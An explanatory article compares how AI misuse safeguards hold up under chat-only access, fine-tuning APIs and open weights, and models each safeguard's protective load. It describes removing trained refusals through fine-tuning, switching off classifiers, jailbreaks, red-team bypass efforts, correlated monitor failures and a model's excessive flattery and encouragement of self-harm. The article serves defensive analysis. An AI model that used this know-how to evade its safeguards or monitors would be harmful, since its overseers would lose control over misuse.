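# How Release Mode Changes Which AI Misuse Safeguards Matter: Chat-Only Access, Fine-Tuning APIs and Open Weights

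## Three ways to release a model, and the safeguards each one leaves in place

An artificial intelligence (AI) model's release mode is how its developer makes it available. The developer can offer the model through a chat window, provide a service that trains it further on a customer's own data, or publish it as a file for anyone to download. This choice determines what users can do to the model and what the developer can still see and control after release.

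The way a developer releases a model also affects protection against misuse, which means deliberately using the model to cause harm, for instance by writing malicious software or seeking help with a biological weapon. Developers call their protections safeguards, a term that covers both a model's trained tendency to refuse and a clause in a contract. Some safeguards are part of the model and are copied along with it, while others run only on the developer's servers.

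### Weights, training and inference

Most current AI models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple, connected processing units. Each connection has a numerical strength called a weight, and together the weights largely determine the network's output for a given input. The weights are set by a training algorithm rather than by hand. The algorithm adjusts them repeatedly to improve the network's outputs on a large set of examples.

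The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey with over 100 expert contributors, describes the main stages of building and using a model. In pretraining, the model processes billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio and learns a broad base of information. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Fine-tuning trains this base model further, on much less data, to suit it to a task or shape its behaviour. Developers may give it example answers to imitate, or reward the outputs that human raters prefer and penalise the others. Inference is the use of the finished model, which produces an output from a user's prompt without changing its weights.

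Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars, according to Bengio and colleagues, while the Chinese company DeepSeek reportedly fine-tuned its model DeepSeek-V3 for about $10,000. Many people who can't afford to build a capable model can therefore afford to modify one, provided they have access to its weights.

A model is only one part of the product people use. ChatGPT, for example, combines several models with a chat interface, web access and content processing. A filter that blocks harmful messages is usually part of the system around the model, so someone who copies the weights does not get the filter.

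### From a gradient of access to three modes

Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, proposed six levels of access, although people often frame the debate over release as a choice between open and closed. The levels were based on systems that developers publicised between 2018 and 2022. Nobody outside the developer can use a fully closed system, as was the case with Google's image generator Imagen. In a gradual or staged release, the developer widens access over time. Under hosted access, users reach a model on the developer's servers through a simple interface, as with the image generator Midjourney. An application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests to the model, gives users more scope for building and research, while the provider can still track their activity and limit their number of requests. With a downloadable model, users can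 copy the weights. A fully open system, such as the language model GPT-J, also comes with its other components, including the training data.

Solaiman's gradient carries a trade-off. As systems become more open, outside audits and research become easier, and control over risks becomes harder.

Solaiman's six levels, though, miss a distinction that matters for misuse. Solaiman observed that some APIs allow only queries and that others also allow fine-tuning, but placed both on the same level. Bengio and colleagues rightly list them separately, because fine-tuning a model changes its weights and, with them, any protection the weights contain. Customers who can only send prompts can't change the weights, whether they type into an app or use a program that calls an API.

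Three modes are therefore enough for comparing safeguards. In chat-only access, users send prompts and receive outputs and cannot change the weights; a prompting API counts as chat-only access even where no human ever sees a chat window. A fine-tuning API is a hosted service in which customers supply training data, or rewards for outputs, that change the weights, while the provider (the company that runs the service) keeps the weights and serves the result. With open weights, anyone can download the model's parameters, run them and modify them, and the developer has no way to recall them. (Parameters are the numbers a model learns in training, weights included.)

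Open-weight release is no longer limited to weak models. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) names the Chinese models GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8 among the capable open-weight models. It also cites a July 2026 estimate by the UK government's AI Security Institute that the leading open-weight models were only four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities.

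Open weights differ from open source. Most developers who publish weights withhold the training data and code, and some attach restrictive licences. But anyone can run or retrain the model without that data or code, so the distinction matters less for misuse than for scientific openness.

Not everyone can use a published model file equally easily. In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) distinguish availability, whether a developer has released a component, from accessibility, whether people have the money, hardware and skill to use it. They calculated that Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model from Meta, needed at least eight high-end graphics processors even when compressed, costing $200,000 or more upfront. A small model that DeepSeek derived from its R1 model could run on a personal computer.

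Users without suitable hardware can rent it or use a company that runs the model for them. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* mentions Amazon, Microsoft, Together AI and Fireworks as companies that can offer open-weight models to their customers. Someone may therefore use an open-weight model through an ordinary account with filters in place. The release mode is still open weights, because a user who dislikes the filters can take the same weights to another host or run them at home.

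### Capability and disposition

A capability is something a model can do and how well it does it. A disposition is what the model is inclined to do with its capabilities. Bengio and colleagues use this distinction to define alignment as a model's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. "Inclined" describes a regularity in the model's outputs across many prompts and implies nothing about feelings or an inner life.

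A safeguard can limit a model's disposition to answer dangerous questions or its capability to answer them, and the difference matters a good deal once users can retrain the model. Suppose a model learned a lot of virology from its training data, and its developer then trained it to refuse dangerous questions on the subject. A tester who sees it refuse learns something about its disposition but almost nothing about its capability, since a differently worded prompt or a little further training might bring the virology out. Now suppose a second model answers every question but had almost no virology in its training data. It has no protective disposition, yet an attacker may get very little from it on that subject.

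### Weight-level and access-level safeguards

Safeguards also differ in where they are located. Weight-level safeguards are in the model's parameters, while access-level safeguards are between the user and the model. Bengio and colleagues make much the same distinction between safeguards "baked into the model parameters" during development and external ones that monitor and control a system in use.

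Trained refusals are the most familiar weight-level safeguard. The model learns to decline harmful requests but keeps the underlying knowledge. Durable values are broader dispositions, such as a general tendency to avoid assisting with serious harm, that persist when somebody trains the weights further or edits them. Dispositions that do not persist do not count as durable values, so a developer may try to produce them and fail. Knowledge removal aims to limit what the model can do. Developers can filter hazardous material out of the training data, confine hazardous knowledge to parts of the model that they can later delete, or apply "unlearning" algorithms, which try to suppress the knowledge after the model has learned it.

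The access-level safeguards are more varied. In fine-tuning data moderation, the provider screens the data a customer uploads to a fine-tuning API before training on it. Classifiers are separate programs, often AI models themselves, that check prompts or outputs and flag or block harmful ones. Monitoring tracks how people use a model, often over many conversations, so the provider can investigate suspicious activity and close accounts. Usage policies state what users may and may not do, in the terms of service for a hosted model or the licence for a downloadable one. Identity checks, or know-your-customer measures, verify who a user is, and sometimes why they need access, before or during use.

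Developers who host their own models normally combine safeguards from both classes. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes several layers of protection, designed so that if one fails, the others can still prevent harm, limit it or alert the company. During training, OpenAI relies most on isolation and monitoring. As access widens, it relies more on the model's alignment and on system-level controls. This layering is sensible, but an outsider who sees an attack fail cannot easily tell which layer stopped it, and measuring each layer's contribution takes separate work.

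### What remains under each release mode

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) stresses four properties of open weights that together explain most of the differences between the release modes.

Users can disable tools external to the model. A developer may publish a filter with the weights, which Casper and colleagues think can be very valuable, but anyone who runs the model can easily leave it out. In joint guidance to businesses, Microsoft and NVIDIA similarly warn that provider-run safeguards "are no longer universally enforceable" for open-weight models (Help Net Security, *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, 2026). A company that runs such a model for its own staff can impose a filter on them, but nobody can impose one on everyone who has the weights.

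Users can also modify the weights. Tampering is any change to a model's weights or internal states that removes a safeguard or adds a harmful capability, and fine-tuning is the usual method. Researchers have elicited harmful behaviour even by fine-tuning on harmless data. People have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. If they are right, defences against tampering can only make the attacker's work harder.

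Attackers can tamper with a model through a fine-tuning API as well as through open weights, so any comparison of release modes should list the API separately. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) reviews earlier experiments in which researchers removed safety training from downloadable models, and one in which researchers removed it from a closed model through the provider's fine-tuning API. According to the review, tampering is far cheaper for the attacker, and irreversible, when the weights are public.

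The third property is irreversibility. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model it hosted itself, and went back to an earlier version after outside evaluators found excessive flattery and encouragement of self-harm. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that, by the count of Casper and colleagues, had over 3 million monthly downloads from the hosting platform Hugging Face. Platforms can take a file down, which hinders casual users, but copies on other sites and private machines remain. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* that repairs face the same problem. A developer can publish a patched version but cannot make anyone install it, and a malicious user who benefits from the flaw has a reason to keep the old one.

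Finally, nobody can monitor the use of open weights centrally. Requests to a hosted model pass through the provider's API, where the provider can check identities, look for misuse and enforce its policies. A model running on a user's own machine sends no such traffic to the developer. This also makes it attractive to a hospital or law firm with confidential data, and Casper and colleagues attribute much of the research value of open weights to the same lack of central control.

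Each cell below shows, in order, whether the safeguard exists in that mode, who operates it, whether the user can switch it off, and whether anyone can revise it after release. Switching a safeguard off means removing it, so a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get past a safeguard) doesn't count, because the safeguard is still in place for the next request.

| Safeguard | Chat-only access | Fine-tuning API | Open weights |
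|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Exist. Developer trains them in. User cannot remove them. Developer can retrain the model. | Exist at the outset. Developer trains them in. Customer's training can weaken or remove them. Provider can retrain the model or withdraw a customer's version. | Exist in the published file. Nobody operates them after release. User can train them away. Developer can publish a new version but cannot replace old copies. |
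| Durable values | Exist if training succeeded. Developer trains them in. User cannot remove them. Developer can retrain the model. | Exist if training succeeded. Developer trains them in. Customer's training may erode them. Provider can retrain the model or withdraw a customer's version. | Exist if training succeeded. Nobody operates them after release. User can train or edit against them without limit. Developer cannot replace old copies. |
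| Knowledge removal | Exists if the developer chose it. Developer carries it out. User cannot train the knowledge back in. Developer can serve a different model. | Exists if the developer chose it. Developer carries it out. Customer can try to train the knowledge back in. Provider can serve a different model. | Exists if the developer chose it. Developer carries it out before release. User can try to train the knowledge back in, with any data. Developer cannot replace old copies. |
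| Fine-tuning data moderation | Absent, since users do no training. | Exists if the provider screens uploads. Provider operates it. Customer cannot switch it off. Provider can revise it at any time. | Absent for anyone who trains on their own or rented hardware. |
| Classifiers | Exist if the provider adds them. Provider operates them. User cannot switch them off. Provider can revise them at any time. | Exist if the provider adds them. Provider operates them on the customised model too. Customer cannot switch them off. Provider can revise them at any time. | Exist only where whoever runs the model adds them. That party operates them. A user who runs the model can switch them off. Developer cannot enforce an update. |
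| Monitoring | Exists if the provider sets it up. Provider operates it. User cannot switch it off. Provider can revise it at any time. | Exists if the provider sets it up. Provider can watch training jobs as well as prompts. Customer cannot switch it off. Provider can revise it at any time. | No central monitoring. A host can watch its own customers. User can avoid this by running the model privately. Developer cannot add it later. |
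| Usage policies | Exist as terms of service. Provider enforces them. User can break them but not cancel them. Provider can revise them. | Exist as terms of service, which can cover training too. Provider enforces them. Customer can break them but not cancel them. Provider can revise them. | Exist as a licence. The licence's owner must pursue violations. User can ignore it. Developer cannot count on new terms reaching old copies. |
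| Identity checks | Exist if the provider requires them. Provider operates them. User cannot switch them off, but can share an account. Provider can tighten them or revoke access. | Exist if the provider requires them. Provider operates them, and can ask for more before it allows training. Customer cannot switch them off, but can share an account. Provider can tighten them or revoke access. | Possible at the point of download. Whoever distributes the file operates them. Any recipient can pass the file on. Nobody can revoke a copy. |

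Publishing a model's weights weakens licences and identity checks but does not remove them entirely. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) acknowledges serious problems with enforcing licence terms. For the most capable models, it proposes that developers allow only credentialed researchers to download the weights, much as biomedical databases such as the UK Biobank restrict access to their records. This is an identity check on downloads, and strictly speaking a model restricted in this way does not have open weights, since not everyone may download it. The restriction also depends on recipients not passing the file on. Solaiman judged download restrictions unreliable as a technical mechanism, because researchers share files within their own circles and the developer cannot monitor this, but she still thought the barrier had some value.

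## How to measure what a safeguard contributes

A safeguard can exist in a release mode and still prevent very little harm there, so comparing release modes requires measuring how much protection each safeguard adds to the others. For example, a classifier may stop nearly every harmful prompt in a test but add almost no protection in use, because the model would have refused most of those prompts anyway. A much weaker safeguard may matter a great deal if it is the only one an attacker faces.

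### The removal test

A safeguard's protective load is how much expected harm would rise if it were removed and the other safeguards stayed in place. Measuring it means comparing expected harm with and without that safeguard, letting attackers adapt in both cases.

Nuclear engineers have worked with this idea for decades. In *Measures of Risk Importance and Their Applications*, Vesely, Davis and colleagues (1983) defined two measures of how much a safety feature matters. "Risk achievement worth" is how much risk rises if the feature fails, and they recommended using it to decide which features to maintain most carefully. "Risk reduction worth" is how much risk would fall if the feature worked perfectly, which helps in choosing what to improve. Protective load is a form of risk achievement worth. Developers can use it to identify which safeguards they most need to keep, which may not be the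 ones they should spend more money on.

Protective load also differs from strength in isolation, the share of harmful attempts that a safeguard stops when tested alone. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) studied checks on AI agents, which are models that operate software tools and can, for example, delete a database. One check was a set of fixed rules that matched patterns in the text of a proposed action. The others were language models acting as judges. On 560 actions that the checks should have blocked, extra rules for cloud services cut the rule set's own miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%. Combined with any three of the judges, however, the extra rules caught nothing new, so they had no protective load.

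In open-weight models the two measures can differ even more. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) compared Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 models before and after removing their refusals, using methods that included fine-tuning on 51 harmful requests paired with compliant answers. It estimated each model's "effective dangerous capability" by multiplying its accuracy on a test of hazardous knowledge by its rate of compliance with dangerous requests. A model with accuracy 0.7 whose compliance rose from 0.1 to 0.9 (invented figures) would go from 0.07 to 0.63. The gap in effective dangerous capability before and after removal widened as models got larger.

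The gap measures how much the refusals block while they are intact. It overstates their protective load under open weights, because attackers can also remove them. The load is the difference between publishing a model with refusals, which attackers must first remove, and publishing it without any. That difference consists of the time and skill attackers need to remove the refusals, plus any resulting loss in output quality, and it may be small even where the gap is large.

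### Cost to attackers

Some safeguards only delay attackers. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring this delay directly. A developer pays a red team (people who attack a system to test it) to obtain answers to a set of harmful requests, and records how many hours each member needs to get past the safeguards.

Their model then converts hours into expected annual harm, *a* × *D* × *P*, where *a* is the number of attempts per year, *D* is the expected damage from a successful one, and *P* is the average chance of success given how long attackers are willing to work. If an attacker needs 100 hours to reach some chance of success with an unprotected assistant, and evading the safeguards takes another 200, the attacker needs 300 hours to reach the same chance with a protected one. Safeguards that every attacker could eventually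 beat may therefore prevent most of the harm if few attackers would work that long.

A safeguard that is hard to evade may still contribute little protection. If evading a classifier takes 200 hours but attackers have another route that avoids it and takes two hours, removing the classifier changes very little.

### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the harm that a model adds beyond what people could already do with other tools. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) builds its framework for judging open-weight releases around this concept. An analyst first identifies the threat, then the existing risk and the existing defences, before looking for evidence that open models add to the risk. The analyst then asks how easily society could defend against the added risk and states the uncertainties.

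Protective load and marginal risk measure different things. In an invented example, an attacker has a 0.10 chance of success using textbooks and web search, 0.12 using a protected model as well, and 0.30 using that model without its classifiers. The model's marginal risk is 0.02, the increase from adding the protected model. The classifiers' protective load is 0.18, the further increase from removing them. The classifiers keep the marginal risk low, so a low marginal risk doesn't show that they are unnecessary.

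Kapoor and colleagues found that six of seven earlier misuse studies had left out parts of the analysis. These omissions made the studies insufficient evidence of added risk but didn't show that their conclusions were wrong. Kapoor and colleagues judged that open models added little risk in automated discovery of software vulnerabilities but a good deal in sexual images of real people made without consent. The judgement about software vulnerabilities concerned models from early 2024 and may not hold for much more capable ones.

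The result depends heavily on the baseline. Kapoor and colleagues allow either the status quo or a more restricted release, such as an API. The second is the useful one for comparing release modes. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) also recommends expressing the increase in risk in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in heart attack deaths is far worse than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths.

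A baseline can also rise over time. If each developer compares its new model with the riskiest ones already available, every release may seem to add little risk while total risk keeps growing. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this a "boiling frog" scenario. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* found that developers' safety policies were inconsistent about whether the baseline included existing AI models.

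### Multiplying the miss rates

The simplest model of layered safeguards assumes that an attempt succeeds only if every layer fails. Each layer has a miss rate, the share of harmful attempts it does not stop. If the layers fail independently, the residual risk, meaning the probability that an attempt succeeds, is the product of the miss rates:

*R* = *m*₁ × *m*₂ × … × *m*ₙ

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) identifies this product as the reasoning behind layered defence, but says that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth." The removal test provides a way to calculate that worth. Removing a layer sets its miss rate, *m*, to 1, so its protective load per attempt is (1 − *m*) multiplied by the miss rates of all the other layers. Multiplying this load by the number of attempts and the damage from each success gives expected harm.

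Every number in the table below is invented. "Account checks" means identity checks and account bans together. With open weights, these checks and the classifiers have a miss rate of 1 because an attacker can run the model privately.

| Release mode | Safeguard | Miss rate | Residual risk if removed | Protective load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat-only access (residual risk 0.005) | Trained refusals | 0.2 | 0.025 | 0.020 |
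| | Classifiers | 0.05 | 0.100 | 0.095 |
| | Account checks | 0.5 | 0.010 | 0.005 |
| Fine-tuning API (residual risk 0.009) | Trained refusals | 0.9 | 0.010 | 0.001 |
| | Fine-tuning data moderation | 0.4 | 0.0225 | 0.0135 |
| | Classifiers | 0.05 | 0.180 | 0.171 |
| | Account checks | 0.5 | 0.018 | 0.009 |
| Open weights (residual risk 0.27) | Trained refusals | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| | Knowledge removal | 0.3 | 0.90 | 0.63 |
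| | Classifiers | 1 | 0.27 | 0 |
| | Account checks | 1 | 0.27 | 0 |

The classifiers have a miss rate of 0.05 in both hosted modes, but their load rises from 0.095 under chat-only access to 0.171 in the fine-tuning API. Customers there can train away most of the refusals, so more of the protection depends on the classifiers. Refusals miss 0.9 of attempts in both the fine-tuning API and open weights, but their load is thirty times greater under open weights, where fewer other layers remain. Their load there is still much smaller than that of knowledge removal.

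Adding the protective loads of individual safeguards does not give their combined load. Under chat-only access, refusals and classifiers have separate loads of 0.020 and 0.095, which sum to 0.115, but removing both raises the residual risk from 0.005 to 0.5. The US nuclear regulator's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (2000) warned of the same problem in reactors in *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments*, noting that each component in a group may look insignificant even when the group is significant. A developer that tests the removal of each safeguard separately, then drops several that seem minor, could raise the risk far more than it expected.

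A safeguard with a high load is also not necessarily the best one to improve. Because the miss rates are multiplied together, halving any one of them halves the residual risk. Reducing the refusals' miss rate from 0.2 to 0.1 helps exactly as much as reducing the classifiers' from 0.05 to 0.025, so the sensible choice is whichever takes fewer resources.

The table also holds every other miss rate fixed when a layer is removed, which may be wrong. Fine-tuning data moderation works partly by blocking data that would destroy the refusals. If removing the moderation raised the refusals' miss rate from 0.9 to 1, the residual risk would rise to 0.025 instead of 0.0225. A removal test on a real system would measure this effect, which the formula omits.

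### Repeated attempts

An attacker whose first prompt fails can try another. If the tries are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. In the chat-only example, refusals and classifiers together let through 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01 of attempts. At that rate, an attacker has a 0.10 probability of succeeding at least once in ten tries, and 0.87 in 200.

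Account bans can determine which of those two figures applies. If the provider bans an attacker after ten tries, and the attacker would otherwise have made 200, the bans have a protective load of 0.77. Account checks had the smallest load of the three chat-only safeguards in the single-attempt table, but here their load is much larger than that of refusals, whose removal would raise the ten-try probability from 0.10 to 0.40. Removing the classifiers would raise it to 0.89, or almost to 1 if the provider relies on their flags to decide whom to ban, because the attacker could then make all 200 tries.

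A ban limits an attacker's attempts only if a new account is hard to get. Clymer and colleagues therefore suggest testing bans separately. In the main test, red-team members keep their accounts, but the developer tells them when it would have banned them and adds time to their scores. A second team tries to get around the identity checks, which shows how much time each ban should add. With open weights, nobody can ban an attacker, who can keep trying for as long as they have hardware to run the model.

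Independence between tries is a strong assumption. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, ran the same automated attack repeatedly on an unprotected model, using 100 harmful requests. The results of two runs had a correlation of 0.62, so requests that succeeded in one run tended to succeed in the other. In the extreme case, where 1% of requests always work and the rest never do, 200 tries at one randomly chosen request would be no more likely to succeed than a single try, and 0.87 would be far too high. If the attacker learns from each failure, as a determined attacker presumably would, 0.87 is too low.

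### Layers that fail together

Multiplying miss rates also assumes that an attempt that gets past one layer is no more likely than any other to get past the next. Engineers have long distrusted this assumption. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which separately written programs for the same task failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on the same hard parts of a problem. Nogueira and colleagues more recently found the same pattern in code written by twelve AI models.

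For two layers that see the same inputs, Alotaibi and Ahmed give the exact residual risk:

*R* = *m*₁*m*₂ + *ρ*√(*m*₁(1 − *m*₁)*m*₂(1 − *m*₂))

Here *ρ* is the correlation between the two layers' failures, and at *ρ* = 0 the combined miss rate is the product of the two individual rates. If the correlation is 0.3 for the chat-only refusals and classifiers, with miss rates of 0.2 and 0.05, together they miss 0.036 of attempts instead of 0.01. If account checks still fail independently, the total residual risk is 0.018, more than three times the original figure. The refusals' load falls from 0.020 to 0.007, since the classifiers now catch more of what the refusals catch. The account checks' load rises from 0.005 to 0.018, because more attempts reach them.

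In Yang's measurements, a rule set and a language-model judge together missed 1.3% of the actions they should have blocked, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent. Two judges that each missed 10.5% should together have missed 1.1% on the same assumption, but they missed 5.2%, so the second judge added much less than its accuracy suggested. Adding a different kind of check worked better, but Yang used a fixed set of actions and no attacker who adapted to the checks. Anyone who knows the rules can write an action that none of them matches.

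The cause of such correlations is hard to identify. Two safeguards may share a blind spot, or some harmful requests may be harder for any safeguard to catch. Yang attributed between 32% and 62% of the excess joint failures between judges to shared difficulty, depending on how he measured it. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards and found no pair whose failures were clearly more correlated than two runs of the same attack with no safeguard present. The safeguards' failures may therefore still be correlated, and choosing more varied mechanisms might not remove all of that correlation.

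Testing each layer separately can also mislead because the attacker writes a different prompt for each one. Two safeguards may both fail to stop the same harmful request even though each would catch the prompt that gets past the other. A provider needs to know how an attacker fares against the whole system, and Alotaibi and Ahmed found that estimates built from separate tests were too low in every comparison precise enough to show a difference. They used two small, old models, so the sizes of their effects may not hold for current systems. The removal test should still attack the whole system, first with every safeguard in place and then again with one removed.

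### Cheaper routes and other models

An attacker has to get past every layer of safeguards within a system but can choose which system to use. Suppose the three modes in the table belong to three equally capable models, and an attacker can use any of them equally easily. The attacker picks the open-weight model, where an attempt succeeds with probability 0.27. Removing the classifiers from the chat-only model would raise the probability of success there to only 0.10, so the attacker would still choose the open-weight model, and the classifiers' load is zero.

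The same reasoning applies among open-weight models. If two equally capable models both lack knowledge removal, each leaves a residual risk of 0.9. Adding knowledge removal to only one leaves the risk at 0.9, because an attacker can download the other. Adding it to both lowers the risk to 0.27. Each developer can truthfully argue that its own safeguard would make no difference, so neither adds it. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* describes AI companies whose safety frameworks already let them lower their protections if a competitor releases a similar model with weaker ones.

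Models are rarely equally capable, which weakens this argument. If a hosted model is clearly more capable than anything attackers can download, its safeguards still provide much of their protection, at least against harms where the extra capability matters. Attackers also differ in what they know and can afford, and some will never run a large model on their own hardware. Anyone reporting a removal test therefore has to state which alternatives they assume are available and who can use them.

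### Safeguards that detect or deter

Some safeguards, such as monitoring, may flag a conversation for a person to review without blocking the attempt. A flag prevents harm only if someone reads it in time and acts on it. In Yang's study, one judge referred 47 of the 560 actions to a human. Its miss rate is 1.4% if those referrals count as caught and 9.8% if they count as missed. This choice reversed five of the study's conclusions, each time in favour of the judge that referred the most cases. Whether a provider should count a flag as protection therefore depends as much on how its staff handle flags as on its software.

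Detecting one attacker can also help protect people from others. In the hypothetical system that Clymer and colleagues describe, the developer retrains the model and its classifiers every 24 hours on newly found jailbreaks. A removal test that lasted only an afternoon would miss this benefit.

Deterrence reduces the number of attempts without changing how often each one succeeds. If an identity check persuades half of all would-be attackers not to start, expected harm falls by half even though the check never rejects a prompt. Red teams are poorly suited to measuring this effect because their members are paid to attack and don't fear arrest. Evidence would have to come from real users or comparable crimes, and it will be limited.

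### When nobody knows the true rates

The real miss rates are unknown, so this arithmetic can make guesses look more precise than they are. A miss rate describes a safeguard facing a particular attacker, and future attackers will behave differently. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests, a classifier cut one attack's success rate to 3%, but a second kind of attack got through 19% of the time. Yang's rule set missed about 6% of the actions it should have blocked in two collections and 53% in a third, which covered subjects the rules weren't written for.

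Analysts can still put bounds on such numbers. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) builds its estimates from historical frequencies, case studies and expert review. Clymer and colleagues admit that their model is a toy model with very uncertain inputs, and suggest erring on the side of caution. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards asked for sensitivity analyses, which vary the inputs to see whether the conclusions change.

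Under the product model, an analyst can rank safeguards by load knowing only the order of their miss rates. A safeguard's load is *R*(1 − *m*)/*m*, where *m* is its miss rate, and *R* is the same for every layer in a system, so the layer with the lowest miss rate always has the highest load. Suppose that under open weights refusals miss between 0.8 and 0.99 of attempts, and knowledge removal between 0.1 and 0.6. Knowledge removal then has at least 2.7 times the load of refusals anywhere in those ranges. With only two working layers, this ranking holds however correlated their misses are, because removing either layer leaves only the miss rate of the other.

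The zeros in the table are even more reliable, because a classifier that the attacker doesn't run provides no protection against that attacker, however accurate it is.

Other conclusions are fragile. If the classifiers' miss rate were 0.19 instead of 0.05, their load under chat-only access would barely exceed that of refusals (0.081 to 0.076), although in the fine-tuning API it would still be nearly three times that of data moderation. The order of refusals and account checks has already changed twice, once with repeated attempts and once with correlated failures. Absolute figures are the least reliable. One plausible correlation more than triples a calculated residual risk of 0.005, so that figure is not enough to decide that a model falls below a release threshold.

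## Chat-only access: classifiers, monitoring and the model's own values

For chat-only access, measured results can replace some of the invented miss rates above. Most of these results come from Anthropic, the US company that develops the Claude models, and concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Classifiers help a great deal against determined attackers asking about those weapons, while trained refusals help fairly little. Their relative importance is different for harms that no classifier covers.

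### The path of a request

A user might ask a hosted model how to obtain a legally restricted chemical. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a design in which an input classifier first scores the prompt for harmfulness. If the score exceeds the provider's chosen threshold, the system blocks the request.

If the prompt passes, the model may decline, help, or answer only a harmless part of the question, depending on how it learned to behave in training. An output classifier checks the answer as the model produces it, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and can stop it partway through.

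Monitoring then links flagged exchanges to accounts, and staff investigate the most worrying cases. They can suspend an account, along with any others they trace to the same person. Engineers can then patch the system, for example by adding the new attack to the classifiers' training data, and the patch applies to every user from their next request.

The connections between these parts need testing too. In Anthropic's first large test, a software error let testers receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer.

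### Classifiers trained from written rules

Anthropic's classifiers start from a list of plain-English rules, which Sharma and colleagues call a constitution. The constitution lists both forbidden and permitted subjects. The chemical weapons version, for instance, forbids help with acquiring restricted chemicals but permits explanations of high-school chemistry. Without the permitted subjects, a classifier would tend to block anything that resembled chemistry.

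The developers then turn the rules into training examples by prompting a "helpful-only" language model, one not trained to refuse, to write requests on each subject and both harmful and harmless answers to them. They create more examples by translating and rewording these and by applying known jailbreaks, and they add a large pool of ordinary harmless text. They fine-tune other language models on the labelled collection to produce the classifiers. When a new threat appears, the developers can revise the rules and generate new examples without collecting real harmful conversations.

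The output classifier has the harder task, because it has to judge an answer before the answer is complete. For an answer of *T* tokens, its training minimises

*L* = *λL*ₙₜₚ + Σₜ BCE(*y*, *p*ₜ), with *t* running from 1 to *T*

Here *y* is 1 if the whole answer is harmful and 0 otherwise, and *p*ₜ is the classifier's estimate, after *t* tokens, of the probability that the whole answer is harmful. BCE (binary cross-entropy) is a penalty that grows as the estimate moves away from *y*. *L*ₙₜₚ is the ordinary penalty for predicting the next token badly, and *λ* sets its weight. Since the sum covers every position, a classifier that recognises a harmful answer only at its last sentence incurs a large penalty. In use, the system stops the answer as soon as the estimate crosses the threshold.

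### The first large test

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 actively took part. It offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a method that works on most harmful questions in a subject instead of just one. The testers tried to get answers to ten CBRN questions. An answer counted if it scored at least half as well as a helpful-only model's answer on a checklist of harmful details.

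None of the 113 reports the testers submitted answered all ten questions, and nine answered more than six. When Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as the helpful-only model gave, no report answered more than five, and no tester answered more than six across all their reports. The team's best estimate of the total effort is 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The estimate may be too high because it relies partly on self-reported hours.

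Because a weapon takes many steps, a safeguard can still be useful even if it lets through six detailed answers out of ten. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model in which an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each of ten independent steps. The chance of getting all ten is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. Real steps are neither independent nor equally difficult, and an attacker might fill some gaps from a textbook, so the figure shows only why partial success is worth much less than complete success.

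The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. The team then built a more usable version, aimed at chemical weapons, which raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points and the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%. They tested this version against automated attacks, but the thousands of hours of human testing were on the prototype. The human test results and the low refusal rate therefore come from different systems, though it is easy to assume they come from one.

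### Removing the layers one at a time

Sharma and colleagues also came close to running the removal test from the previous section. They ran a random tenth of the prompts from the human test against systems with different layers of safeguards. The attacks succeeded about 16% of the time against the helpful-only model and 14% against a model with refusal training. Adding an input classifier to the refusal-trained model cut this to 2%, and adding an output classifier as well cut it to 0.5%.

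Removing both classifiers would raise the success rate from 0.5% to 14%, so their joint protective load is 13.5 percentage points. Removing only the output classifier would raise it to 2%. The refusals' load is unknown because the team did not run the classifiers on a model without refusal training. If the refusals and the classifiers failed independently, removing the refusals would raise the rate from 0.5% to only about 0.57%.

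These prompts probably understate what classifiers contribute, because attackers who faced no classifiers could ask more plainly. Testers wrote the prompts while the classifiers were running, and many altered their questions so much that even the unprotected model gave few useful answers.

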